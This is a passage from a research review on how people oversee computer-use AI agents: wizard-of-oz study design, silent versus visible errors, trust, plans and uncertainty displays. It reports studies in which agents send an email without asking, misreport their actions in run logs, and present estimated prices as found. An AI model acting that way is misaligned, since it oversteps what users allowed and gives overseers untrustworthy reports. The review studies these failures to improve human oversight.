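|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Reads the request without moving the cursor | The sign that the agent is running |
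| 6 | Opens the date field | The calendar |
| 9 | Clicks 1 September | The correct arrival date |
| 12 | Clicks 4 September | The wrong departure date, marked in the calendar |
| 15 | Closes the calendar | "1–4 September" in small type |
| 18 | Starts the search | A list of homes |
| 21 | Opens the first home | Its page, with a price for three nights |
| 24 | Posts the completion message | A statement that the task is complete |

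At each step, the cursor rests for two seconds, then moves in a straight line for one second and clicks. A cursor moved by hand tends to curve, overshoot and hover, so it would be safer to have a small program move it to the next preset point whenever the wizard presses a key. This would also give the wizard time to read the chat.

The error is easy to see for the three seconds the calendar is open. After that, the participant has to read the small type or work out that the price covers one night too few. The timing therefore separates people who watch the cursor from those who check the result.

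The script also needs rules for interruptions. If the participant presses the button before the twelfth second, the wizard stops at once. When the participant repeats the request, the wizard starts over and makes the same mistake, since the participant hasn't seen it yet. If the participant complains about the dates after the mistake, the wizard corrects them without apologising or explaining. If the participant asks for something else, such as a cheaper home, the wizard does that and leaves the wrong dates in place. The wizard answers any general question about the agent with the same prepared reply, that it can only carry out tasks on this website.

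The log should record the time of every click, message and interruption, along with any departure from the script. A screen and sound recording shows when the participant first mentions the dates. If a participant presses the button at 17 seconds and says "no, the fifth", the researchers know that the participant took five seconds to react to the mistake. If a participant accepts the booking without comment, they can count an error that the participant missed, or at least didn't mention, and ask about it in the interview. Schlögl and colleagues spoke to one researcher whose team had lost data through faulty logging, so it is worth testing the log in a pilot session.

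### Hiding the wizard and owning up afterwards

Seven of the 20 interviewees said it was hard to convince participants that they were dealing with a machine. Researchers can rarely be sure they succeeded without asking participants, but a direct question such as "Did you think this was a person?" gives them the idea that it was.

Khadpe and colleagues asked participants how they thought the system worked technically. Two people read the answers separately and identified the same 13 participants as suspecting a human. These participants were suspicious mostly because the wizard had made a typing error or taken too long to reply. One wrote that they were "like 90% sure it's not a bot". The researchers excluded all 13 and reported a suspicion rate of 10.4 percent, which matches the planned sample of 125. But 140 people remained after the exclusions, so the rate was closer to 8.5 percent. Excluding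 suspicious participants is sensible, but it may remove some of the most observant ones, which would matter in a study of who notices errors.

A more convincing disguise misleads participants more completely. One of Schlögl's interviewees said that this deception has to be handled with care, and Schlögl and colleagues consider an appropriate debriefing vital. Gmeiner and colleagues revealed the human operators at the end of the closing interview, after participants had given their opinions of the agent. If the debriefing comes earlier, participants may start judging the wizard instead of the agent.

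But a debriefing can't undo a loss of privacy. Someone who thinks only software is following the screen may leave open a page they would have closed in front of a stranger. Participants in Khan's study had agreed to the recording of their screens and voices, so they knew researchers might see the material later, but not that one was reading along. In a later study with a working prototype, Khan and colleagues had participants operate the researcher's computer remotely, which kept the participants' own files and browsing out of view. This setup would also suit a wizard study, along with test accounts and invented payment details. Researchers can also say truthfully at the start that a member of the team will observe the session, without saying who moves the cursor.

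### Replaying a recorded agent

A replay study removes much of the live performance, because the operator only has to choose the right continuation when the participant does something.

| | Live wizard | Replay | Real agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | High, but the wizard's behaviour varies | Very high; the agent's steps are the same for everyone | Low; runs can differ even for the same request |
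| Realism | Human timing and mistakes chosen by researchers | Can show recorded agent behaviour, but in a fixed situation | Real speed and real mistakes |
| Freedom to respond | Almost any request, within the script's limits | Only the prepared continuations | Whatever the agent can handle |

In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) used a replay to compare two ways of supervising a computer use agent. One was an ordinary chat beside a view of the agent's screen. The other, TaskVM, listed what the user wanted changed, what had to stay the same, and what the applications currently showed. If the user wanted to postpone a project briefing, for example, the calendar entry and the team announcement had to change, but a paid flight booking had to stay the same. The user could edit this list, pause the agent or ask it to roll back earlier steps.

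Comparing live systems would have mixed the effects of the interface with those of the agent's performance. In automated tests, TaskVM fully succeeded on 21 of 36 tasks and took about nine minutes per task, while an agent without it fully succeeded on 18 and took about four. The replay kept the agent's steps, the application events and the timing of errors identical in both conditions. Participants were therefore unlikely to experience TaskVM's longer waits, which may have raised their ratings of it.

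All 37 participants used both interfaces, 19 starting with TaskVM and 18 with the chat. They completed three tasks with each interface, from a set of eight that included scheduling, office work and customer records. The agent worked alone until something went wrong, such as a simulated colleague making a conflicting change, and the participant had to step in. If a participant typed something the script didn't cover, the operator steered the session back to the script and noted this in the record. The experimenter also had a prompt ready in case the scripted error failed to appear, which is odd because the study otherwise describes its errors as fixed.

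Participants trusted TaskVM more than the chat, with average ratings of 5.54 and 4.36 on a seven-point scale. They also felt more able to correct and redirect the agent (5.56 against 4.63). Differences in overall workload and usability favoured TaskVM but could have been due to chance. The researchers made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made, so the results for trust and control deserve more weight than those that only just reached significance.

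Eleven people rolled back the agent's work with TaskVM, for a total of 17 rollbacks, compared with two people and four rollbacks with the chat. Thirteen of the 17 came in tasks that hadn't called for a rollback. TaskVM's visible rollback control probably explains much of the difference, since chat users had to think of asking to undo the work.

In some tasks, participants also rated their confidence and then answered questions about what the agent had changed. Their average confidence was about 70 percent with either interface, but they answered every question correctly in only 12 of 21 cases with TaskVM and 9 of 20 with the chat. The samples are too small to establish a difference between the interfaces, but participants appeared overconfident with both.

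The scores for the participants' own interventions are harder to explain. By the end of the task, 18 people had succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with the chat, one with neither, and nobody with both. Yang and colleagues attribute this to individual behaviour. But if success with one interface had no bearing on success with the other, about nine people should have succeeded with both, and more if some people were simply better at intervening. The split closely matches the two groups who started with different interfaces, so session order or task assignment may have largely determined who succeeded, even though the agent's behaviour was held constant.

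Fourteen participants later returned to try TaskVM with a live model on their own tasks. They reported less workload than in their replay sessions, but they were also the people who had benefited most from TaskVM in the replay study. Their workload in that study had been almost 25 points lower with TaskVM than with the chat, on a 100-point scale, while those who did not return had shown practically no difference. Four of the 14 described unscripted failures by the live model, such as retry loops and repeated actions.

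## What do people want to see when the agent works normally?

In the Apple study, the agent found the San Diego home and the yellow iPad without trouble, so participants could say what they wanted from an agent that works normally. They fairly consistently wanted to be able to see what the agent was doing, but didn't plan to spend their time watching it. Cheng and colleagues group their findings by subject rather than by task, so some of these remarks may come from people who had just watched the agent fail.

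### Visible, but not always watched

Participants said the agent's actions should always be visible on the screen. They saw this visibility as a major advantage over agents that work through an API, which lets programs exchange data without a visual interface. P11, an engineer, thought watching would make users more confident that the agent was doing what they intended. P19 spoke of "a perception that human still have control", although a visible cursor doesn't by itself let anyone stop the agent.

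The cursor also helped P4 see where the agent was trying to click. P2 pointed out that watching the agent scroll would show how thorough it had been, because a user who saw it look at only six rentals would know that it had chosen from those six, which the message "task completed" would not show. Participants also wanted to be able to tell the agent's actions from their own, for instance by a different cursor colour.

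One participant, P3, objected that the agent would save little time or energy if they had to watch every step. Some participants preferred to do their own work while the agent ran in the background, particularly if the task was low-risk or they felt confident in the agent. They then wanted to know whether it was making progress, roughly how long the run would take, and whether each step had succeeded.

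These were only predictions, but in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) recorded what people actually do while an agent works. They first interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, although this tended to feel like wasted time. Eleven said they switched to other work. One had caught an agent looking in the wrong folder, but most found the agents' running accounts of their reasoning hard to follow.

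The researchers then gave 16 people two tasks each, either making short promotional videos or building small web tools, and logged 119 waits. With the ordinary interface, participants spent 35 percent of their waiting time away from the agent's tab. They left the tab during 26 of 56 waits, even though the median wait lasted only 76 seconds.

An agent that books a home may hold people's attention better than one that makes a video, because there are clicks to follow. People in the video tasks, who saw little more than a spinner, switched away much more. But people switched away even though all of them were thinking aloud in front of a facilitator and had only one task, so they would probably do it more often outside the study. P3's prediction therefore looks sound, and a designer who relies on the moving cursor to keep users informed should expect them to miss much of the run.

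### Does the process matter if the result is right?

If people don't watch, they might care only about the result. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real agents, on a much larger scale than the Apple study. On the project's website, a user sets up a cloud computer, writes a task, and watches two anonymous agents attempt it on identical machines. The user then picks the better agent or declares a tie, and says whether each one did the task correctly. The researchers collected 3,418 votes from 1,058 people, most of them paid crowd workers, and kept 2,201 votes on 12 agents after filtering.

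Correctness mattered most. The more often an agent was right, the more often users preferred it, and the relationship was nearly linear. When both agents were right, users didn't consistently prefer the one that took fewer steps or responded faster. However, they judged from recordings, so a slow agent may have bothered them less than it would in everyday use.

Users also cared about the process. In 100 cases that the researchers examined closely, users sometimes preferred an agent that failed, provided it had understood the request, made some progress or tried to correct itself. This was most evident in open-ended tasks, which had no single right answer.

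The results for CoAct-1, an agent that can run code as well as click, are also weak evidence that visible actions matter to users. Users marked 41.8 percent of its runs correct, compared with 37.4 percent for OpenAI's Operator, yet it ranked just below Operator. Wang and colleagues say its standing with users suffered because its coding errors often didn't show in the recording. However, CoAct-1 had only 110 votes, and the difference in rank is small.

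People who vote in such a comparison have to look at both runs, so they pay more attention to the process than someone who does other work while the agent runs. The agents also date from 2024 and 2025, and even the best were right only about half the time. As agents improve, users will more often compare two correct runs, and how each agent worked may then matter more to their choice.

### How much detail, and about what

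Participants in the Apple study disagreed about how much an agent should explain, but P19 offered a useful rule. P19 wanted an explanation whenever the agent had to make a decision or reason something out, but not when it was clicking the only button on a page. In the San Diego task, the user has already given the city, dates, guests and dog, so they learn little from being told that the agent is filling them in. But if five homes fit and the agent opens one, the user may well want to know whether it chose the cheapest or simply the first.

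Others cared more about how much the agent showed them. P20 wanted to be able to switch off progress reports and hear from the agent only at the end. P15 suggested "progressive disclosure", where the agent shows its main steps and the user can open any of them to see more. For tasks with some risk, P17 wanted to follow along in real time to make sure nothing unexpected happened.

People find it hard to decide how much the agent should show, even when they design the display themselves. Liang and colleagues watched people try this with AgentUXlab (called AgentBuilder in an earlier version of the paper), a tool for designing an agent's behaviour and interface without writing code. Designers choose whether the chat shows the name of each action, a description, the agent's reasoning, or some combination. They can also have a marker appear on the web page for five seconds before each action.

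Before building the tool, the researchers interviewed 12 people, half of whom had professional experience relevant to agents. One warned about overwhelming users with unnecessary information, and another said "everybody wants something different". Fourteen other people at the same company then had 30 minutes to improve a real agent that ordered from a coffee chain's website.

One person made the agent report as much as possible and found "way too much text" in the chat. Another hid nearly everything to avoid overloading the user, and then didn't notice the agent putting four croissants in the cart. Although participants paid close attention, seven of the 14 lost track of whether the agent was running, stuck, finished or waiting for them. Seven paused the agent to catch up. More text doesn't solve this, because users have to read the chat and watch the page at the same time. One participant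 gave up on the chat and watched only the page.

Six participants also wanted more information for themselves, as the people building the agent, than they thought its users would want. One designed a display that showed only the names of actions, then couldn't work out the agent's strategy from it when the agent went through the menu one category at a time looking for drinks with oat milk. The difference matters for the Apple study because most of its participants were engineers, who may have wanted to see the agent's reasoning partly out of professional habit. But Liang and colleagues didn't ask the coffee chain's customers, so the idea that users want less information is still a guess by people who build software.

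Pu and colleagues tested something close to P19's rule. Their tool, Sidecar, adds a panel beside the agent's chat that lists decisions the agent made without instructions from the user, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs. It also suggests ideas to explore and has its own chat. With Sidecar, participants spent 13 percent of their waiting time away from the agent's tab, compared with 35 percent without it. Their median rating for how involved they felt in what the AI was doing rose from 3.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale. Six people found an unwanted decision while the agent was still working.

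But the median rating for mental demand also doubled with the panel, from 2.5 to 5. The researchers compared the whole panel with no panel, so the list of decisions may explain only part of the improvement. Some decisions were also not worth showing. One designer was happy to leave the program's algorithm to the agent and didn't need a question about it. She would rather have known where the agent got the spacing and the font. P19's rule should probably be limited so that the agent explains only the choices that the particular user would want to make.

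### What changed people's wishes

In the Apple study, what participants wanted to see depended partly on how clear their goal was. P15 described automating a website routine with exact steps in an exact order, and expected the agent to carry it out and perhaps report back at the end. P19 imagined planning a trip to an unfamiliar country and wanted a collaborator that suggested options along the way. Users who know what the result should be can judge it at the end, but those who are still exploring need to see what the agent finds as it works so they can figure out what to ask for.

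Familiarity with the site also mattered. Participants were comfortable delegating work on an interface they knew well, but on an unfamiliar one they wanted to see intermediate steps and have the agent pause for confirmation, even if little was at stake. P20, for example, had never registered a bus card and would want the agent to do it step by step, even though a mistake wouldn't do much harm. The researchers didn't compare familiar and unfamiliar sites, so this finding rests on examples participants came up with themselves.

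Whether the user was watching also mattered. P15 imagined an agent that could tell: if the user was present and wanted to be involved, it would talk through low-risk decisions, and if the user had left, it would make them alone and report them later. An agent could check whether its tab is in front, but that wouldn't reliably show attention, since one of Pu's participants deliberately left the agent on screen while using a phone.

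These wishes can also conflict. For example, someone registering a bus card on an unfamiliar site might ask for step-by-step explanations, then leave the room and not be there to read them. Cheng and colleagues don't say which wish should take priority.

### Springfield and Apple TV: guess or ask?

Participants disagreed about whether the agent should guess or ask in the two ambiguous tasks, Springfield and Apple TV (which can mean a device or a streaming service).

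Some participants accepted a guess if a wrong one would do little harm. P17 objected when the agent guessed between completely different products, but not in a later task where the choice seemed to matter less. Others thought the agent could guess well if it knew enough about them. P2 suggested taking missing travel dates from the user's calendar, and P3 suggested looking at how the agent had handled similar requests before. P2 also wanted the agent to ask before using such information.

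P5 compared the agent to a personal assistant, who would be expected to know which city P5 was in. Knowing the city would help the agent book a restaurant, but it could lead the agent to choose the wrong Springfield for a holiday home, since people usually book those away from where they are.

Other participants wanted the agent to ask, especially when they were still exploring. P13 worried about ending up on the page for one product without learning that another existed. Cheng and colleagues suggest in their discussion that users may accept a guess if a detour carries little risk but want a question when the stakes are high. P13's worry doesn't fit that pattern, because users can't correct a choice they don't know the agent has made, even if the wrong page does no harm. An agent could partly address this worry by guessing and then saying which Springfield it chose and that there are others,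 but this helps only if the user reads the message.

Participants also had different ideas about when the agent should ask the question. P17 suggested checking the request for ambiguity before the agent starts. P1 would have raised it in the plan, where the user could see "Springfield, Illinois" and change it. P18 wanted the agent to stop when it finds several options and ask which one to take. If the agent asks early, the user is still at the screen. Once it has found the options, it can ask about the ones the site offers, but it has to wait for an answer if the user has left.

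In *Agent-Initiated Interaction in Phone UI Automation*, Kahlon, Galgani and colleagues (2025) adopted the rule that an agent should wait to ask about a choice until it reaches that choice in the app. Two professional annotators went through 772 recordings of people doing tasks in more than 250 phone apps. Each played a human assistant who operates the phone for someone who can't, and marked the first step at which they would have to ask the user something. For example, if the user wants shoes in size 44, the assistant doesn't ask about the brand until the app offers a choice of brands.

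Under this rule, 27.5 percent of the tasks needed a question, and only a fifth of those questions came before the first step. These figures don't show when users would prefer to be asked, because the rule itself postponed many of the questions. An assistant could ask about the brand at the start, for example, but some questions can't come earlier. If someone asks to cancel tomorrow's meeting and has forgotten that there are two, the agent won't know to ask which one until it opens the calendar.

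In a sample of 100 questions, 89 asked for missing information, and 74 of these offered a fixed set of options. Only seven asked for confirmation, partly because the researchers had excluded questions that a general policy might require, such as requests for permission before any payment.

The annotators also scored each question from 1 to 5 for how necessary it was. "Which picture would you like to use?" got a 5 when the gallery held several suitable pictures of plants. Asking whether to add a subject to an email got a 3, and asking whether to use the default download folder got a 1. Even with detailed guidelines, the two annotators agreed only moderately on which steps needed a question. Their kappa was 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. So it isn't surprising that 20 people without guidelines disagreed about Springfield. The annotators had to assume they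 knew nothing about the user, whereas an agent with access to P2's calendar would have less to ask.

When Kahlon and colleagues gave the same job to Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024, it asked far too often. One of the two best versions identified 62 percent of the steps that needed a question, but only 16 percent of its questions came at such steps. Newer models may well do better, but the result shows how an agent that follows P18's advice could become tiresome. One of Liang's participants designed an agent that asked for plenty of input, then decided after trying it that this "is too much work for the user".

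Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the votes they collected. Agents won most often when they asked the user one or two questions, and less often when they asked none or many. This correlation may reflect the agents and tasks as much as the questions. Claude Sonnet 4, which topped the ranking, was also good at asking for missing details, and an agent that asks four times may be stuck on a hard task. Still, agents often had reason to ask, since users' requests averaged about 17 words and often left out details such as where to find a file.

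### Should the agent show a plan?

The mock agent in the Apple study didn't show its plans, and participants disagreed about whether an agent should. Some thought it should always show its plan before starting. P13 called this "a way of checking that I was correctly understood", and P4 called it "pre execution debugging". P6 wanted the agent to point out risky steps in the plan, such as a payment or a change to personal information, and ask for approval in advance.

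Others thought plans were useful only for some tasks, particularly those that were long, risky or new to the agent. P8 would look at a plan only before leaving the agent to do a long task, to see roughly what it would do. P15 thought plans would be useful for tasks that span several websites, such as booking flights and hotels together. P4 also appears in this group, saying that a plan doesn't need every detail and that users shouldn't have to confirm each step. The two groups may disagree less than they seem to, because a short plan that users can ignore would satisfy most of them.

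A plan works as a check when it shows how the agent has interpreted the request. For the San Diego task, "open the site, search for San Diego, enter the dates" only repeats the request, and a user could approve it without learning anything. For the Springfield task, "search for homes in Springfield, Illinois" shows which Springfield the agent has chosen, and a user who meant Massachusetts can correct it at once. A plan can't show a choice that comes up only during the task, such as the one caused by the second meeting in the calendar. It also doesn't prevent slips, because an agent can plan to enter 5 September and still click on the 4th.

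Participants also wanted the agent to tell them when its plan changed during the run. P18's reason was that the user has agreed to one thing and the agent is now doing another, which is especially serious if it is buying something. P2 wanted the agent to highlight the change, either as it happened or at the end, with a note such as "FYI I changed this thing".

When the agent should tell the user about a change of plan depends on what it does next. Suppose it can't find a filter for waterfront homes and decides to search all homes under $500 instead. If it stops at the list of results, a note at the end is enough, because the user can still reject the results. If it goes on to book a home, it needs to tell the user about the change before it pays.

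## Do people notice the agent's errors, and what happens to their trust?

In the Apple study, the wizard's loops were visible failures, while the wrong dates on the rental site were a silent error. In the shop, the participant asked for an iPad mini in the colour starlight with a warranty, and the agent silently selected the wrong warranty. To notice either mistake, the participant has to compare the result with the request, and for the warranty they also have to know what the options mean.

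Cheng and colleagues don't report how many participants spotted the wrong dates or the wrong warranty, so their study is evidence of what people think about silent errors, but not of how often people miss them.

### What participants said about errors

Several participants pointed out that a user who wasn't paying full attention could easily miss an error, so they wanted the agent to notify them of problems. P9 suggested marking where the error occurred on the screen and describing the error in words. P17 wanted the agent to come back before it got stuck, explain that it couldn't find what the user had asked for, and offer some options.

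These suggestions would work better for the loop than for the wrong dates. Software can detect that it has opened the same menu five times, but an agent that detected it had clicked the wrong date would presumably have corrected it. As Cheng and colleagues note, the agent would have to evaluate its own actions to report such errors. Comparing the booking page with the request at the end should catch a misplaced click, but would be less likely to catch a misunderstanding, because a model that has misread the request once may well misread it again. Most notifications might then be about failures that users could have seen anyway.

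Participants were more forgiving when a task was exploratory. P9 expected an agent to succeed at a specific request, but wouldn't be surprised if it made a mistake with a more general one. This is reasonable, since a request for holiday ideas has no single right answer. However, the scripted loops and wrong selections all followed specific requests, so participants had little chance to show this forgiveness in practice.

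*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) tested a related idea with 577 people. They watched an AI diagram tool fail 10, 30 or 50 percent of the time, with the failures on either easy or hard tasks. They could then pay to use the tool on further tasks and earned money whenever it succeeded. If people excuse failures on hard tasks, those who saw failures only on hard tasks should have been willing to pay more. The researchers expected difficulty to matter but found no consistent effect. Hard tasks aren't the same as exploratory ones, but the result is a reason to be cautious about people's predictions of how forgiving they would be.

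### What the Apple study says about trust

Cheng and colleagues write only that errors "can sometimes undermine trust", particularly when they involve hallucinations (content a model has made up). They attribute the point about hallucinations to one participant, P5. None of the scripted errors was clearly a hallucination, because the agent picked real but wrong options, so P5 may have been thinking of other AI systems. It is still plausible that hallucinations damage trust more than other errors, because a wrong date looks like a slip, whereas an invented rental home would make a user wonder what else the agent had invented.

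The study didn't measure trust, but some of what participants did suggests that it doesn't collapse as soon as an agent makes a mistake. People who interrupted the agent commonly wanted to give it a new command. When the agent couldn't find a yellow iPad mini, for example, P18 wanted to tell it to forget about the colour and move on. These participants hadn't given up on the agent, but they had tasks to finish, so this doesn't prove that they trusted it.

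### How often people miss silent errors

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared correct work, silent errors and visible failures in a controlled experiment. The agent wrote code instead of operating websites, but the comparison is close to the one in the Apple study. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python programming skills completed six short tasks. In each task, the agent wrote a small piece of a program, and the participant could read the code, run it on examples, question the agent or make changes.

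Two of the six pieces were correct and two contained a silent error. The other two failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. Participants had to pass this check to move on, but the researchers had told them it covered only basic functions. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds. The faulty version ignored refunds, so if a customer paid $50 and got it all back, it gave a total of $50 instead of zero.

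Participants fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 cases (39 percent). Success ranged from one in 12 on the hardest task to nine in 12 on the refund task, so the average depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted. More skilled programmers did better, but people with more experience of AI agents did not. The study can't give a fair success rate for visible failures because participants weren't allowed to ignore them.

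After each task, participants rated how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where they had missed the error, they chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Halfway through, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent errors they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent, but their confidence hardly changed.

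Most people who missed an error had made some effort to check. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required check, but their extra checks often could not have revealed the mistake. In 23 cases they did something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work. In 40 cases they looked into a risk specific to the task, and 35 of these checks produced evidence of the error. Participants misread or overlooked that evidence five times and recognised the error the other 30 times. They fixed 26 of those 30 errors, and fixed two more errors by other means.

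On the rental site, a general check would mean glancing at the booking page to see that it looks normal, and a specific check would mean comparing the departure date with the request. Comparing dates is much easier than finding a fault in a program, so people who check a booking carefully would probably catch more than 39 percent of wrong dates. But the programmers knew they were responsible for the result and had no other work to do, which may not be true of someone booking a holiday during a meeting.

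The researchers also looked for outward signs of careful checking. Smart glasses recorded where participants looked, a watch recorded their heart rate and breathing, and software logged their typing and cursor movements. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the error, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it. They also spent more of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Heart rate and breathing didn't differ reliably between the two outcomes. Some eye movements seemed to differ, but those differences disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own failures.

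Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who caught one silent error and missed the other rated their checking almost a full point more thorough, on average, for the one they caught. People seem to have some sense of how thoroughly they checked but to be poor at judging whether they checked enough.

### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

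Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One had stopped checking the system's work once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another said that seeing an AI cite an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things. This fits P5's remark about hallucinations, though here the invented article changed the person's behavior as well as their feelings.

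The experiment tested whether people stay more careful after a visible failure. Participants fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only one of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues think the extra care may fade quickly, but describe this evidence as suggestive.

The drop to 9 percent is also hard to explain as a warning wearing off. Participants who got the silent error before the visible failure in a set of three tasks fixed 39 percent of the silent errors. If a warning wears off, people should return to roughly that level. The difference between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the group with a correct task in between had only six people, so a few inattentive participants could have produced much of the drop.

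### Can people find errors in the record of a run?

Someone who didn't watch the agent can still read what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well this works, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, which describes each action in text and saves screenshots. It is one of the nine agents that the Apple team reviewed.

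In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. The agent made errors in one of nine completed attempts to add a pizza to a shopping cart, five of ten to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of 12 to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the ten incorrect aquarium calculations, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got to the right answer. An estimated price is easy to miss in an otherwise sensible calculation.

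The record can also be wrong. In the failed pizza order, it showed that the agent had added three items. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart held only two. Another participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, then said, "I'm just gonna trust it." This is reliance more than trust, since the participant had just given a good reason to doubt the agent.

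The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a list of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. One such assumption was that a family buying museum passes didn't want to bring guests. Participants recognised wrong answers 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the text and 65 percent with the list. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of this difference.

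When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The process in the wrong-dates run would seem reasonable too, since its steps are the same as those of a correct run.

For the third study, the researchers added the list to the full record and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the ordinary record and four with the new display, and half of the answers were wrong. They were right 73 percent of the time with the ordinary record and 77 percent with the new display. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers either way, and that the small improvement came from correct answers, of which they wrongly rejected two with the ordinary record and none with the new display. They found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

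It also changed how confident they were in their judgements, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Participant's judgement | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the ordinary record, participants were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so doubt was a useful reason to look again. With the new display, they were about equally confident in both cases. These averages are based on only 11 missed errors per display, but they suggest that a clearer summary can remove that doubt without helping people catch more errors.

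Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the green tick beside each completed requirement may have contributed. They added the ticks by hand based on the agent's own account, so participants saw a tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement.

### Where trust and checking part

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) looked more directly at trust in the agent, which is different from confidence in one's own judgement. The study involved 248 people and an agent that wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. The six tasks, set in a simulated environment, carried different levels of risk and included booking a flight and making a credit card payment. The researchers analysed how involving users in planning and in execution affected users' trust and the task results.

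He, Demartini and Gadiraju found that the agent could work well when the plan was good and users got involved in the execution where necessary. They also found that users "can easily mistrust" agents whose plans seem plausible. "Mistrust" normally means too little trust, but a plausible plan seems more likely to produce too much, so the wording is ambiguous. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues summarise the study as finding that user involvement in planning doesn't support appropriate trust. If users trusted the agent too much, they were like the participants who accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. A plan might then also be an unreliable check on the agent, though some participants in the Apple study wanted one for that purpose.

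In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, handle files, browse the web and send messages. The students completed five tasks in a fixed order and rated each one on several five-point scales.

| Task, in order | Success | Trust | Agent should ask first | Need to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
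| Find a tuition deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Find the final version of an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

Trust was lowest for the email, and all 20 students commented that the agent had sent it without asking. Many thought the email itself was good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", the user's regret that the agent acted without permission even though it did the job well. Their explanation is convincing, but the email also got the lowest rating for success, so its quality may have lowered trust too.

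The fixed task order makes it hard to separate the effect of each task from the effect of what came before it. Still, trust was highest in the task right after the email, so a bad experience with one task didn't stop the students from trusting the agent with the next. This may not be a recovery in the usual sense, because comparing internships is safer than writing to a professor.

The students' wish to check the result changed much less than their trust, and its differences between tasks could have been due to chance. Some students said they would check the assignment file themselves because the consequences of submitting the wrong version would be too serious, not because they doubted the agent. By contrast, the participant who accepted the aquarium result had a doubt but went ahead anyway. The students' ratings can't show how often people check without doubting the agent, or go ahead despite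 a doubt, because the researchers asked about the need to check and didn't measure whether anyone did.

### Would it help if the agent admitted uncertainty?

Participants in the Apple study thought an agent should admit when it isn't sure. P14 said it would help a lot if the agent asked for clarification, for example when about to spend money, because this would show it had "some logic" about when to use the user's information. P19 wanted it to say plainly when it was unable or not allowed to do something.

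P14's reasoning is sensible, since a well-timed question is some evidence that the agent can tell a risky step from a harmless one. But a simple rule can make the agent ask before every payment, even when it has selected the wrong dates and isn't uncertain about them. The user might then trust the agent more without having learned whether the dates are right.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that agents could indicate when they lack knowledge, so users can adjust their expectations and pay closer attention. Experiments with chatbots and other AI advice give this idea mixed support. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) summarises earlier work in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people more likely to check information themselves and less likely to follow wrong suggestions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites medical research in which AI advice led to more accurate diagnoses when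 it came with confidence scores.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's advice, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A user who reacts this way will reject some good bookings along with the bad ones.

Showing uncertainty can even discourage checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways to display it in a large experiment. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens (words or parts of words) made people agree with the AI more often overall. A more structured display, which marked uncertain relations, led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. They appear to have relied on the displayed uncertainty instead of looking for outside evidence.

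Among the studies of computer use agents described here, those of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new display come closest to testing what happens when an agent admits uncertainty. The display listed the agent's assumptions and put a yellow question mark beside any requirement the agent couldn't confirm. Participants liked the assumptions, and in the second study two people used them to find errors. Another ranked the list of requirements first because it was the only summary that showed what the agent had failed to find. In the third study, however, participants didn't catch more wrong answers, and they were more confident about the ones they missed. The display also added links, highlights and green ticks, so these results can't be attributed to admitting uncertainty alone.

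Admitting uncertainty can help only with errors the agent has some reason to suspect. In the aquarium task, the agent looked for the youth price and didn't find it, so it could have said that its figure was an estimate. But an agent that clicks the wrong date without noticing can't warn the user about it. If the agent usually warns about problems, the lack of a warning may even make the booking look safer.

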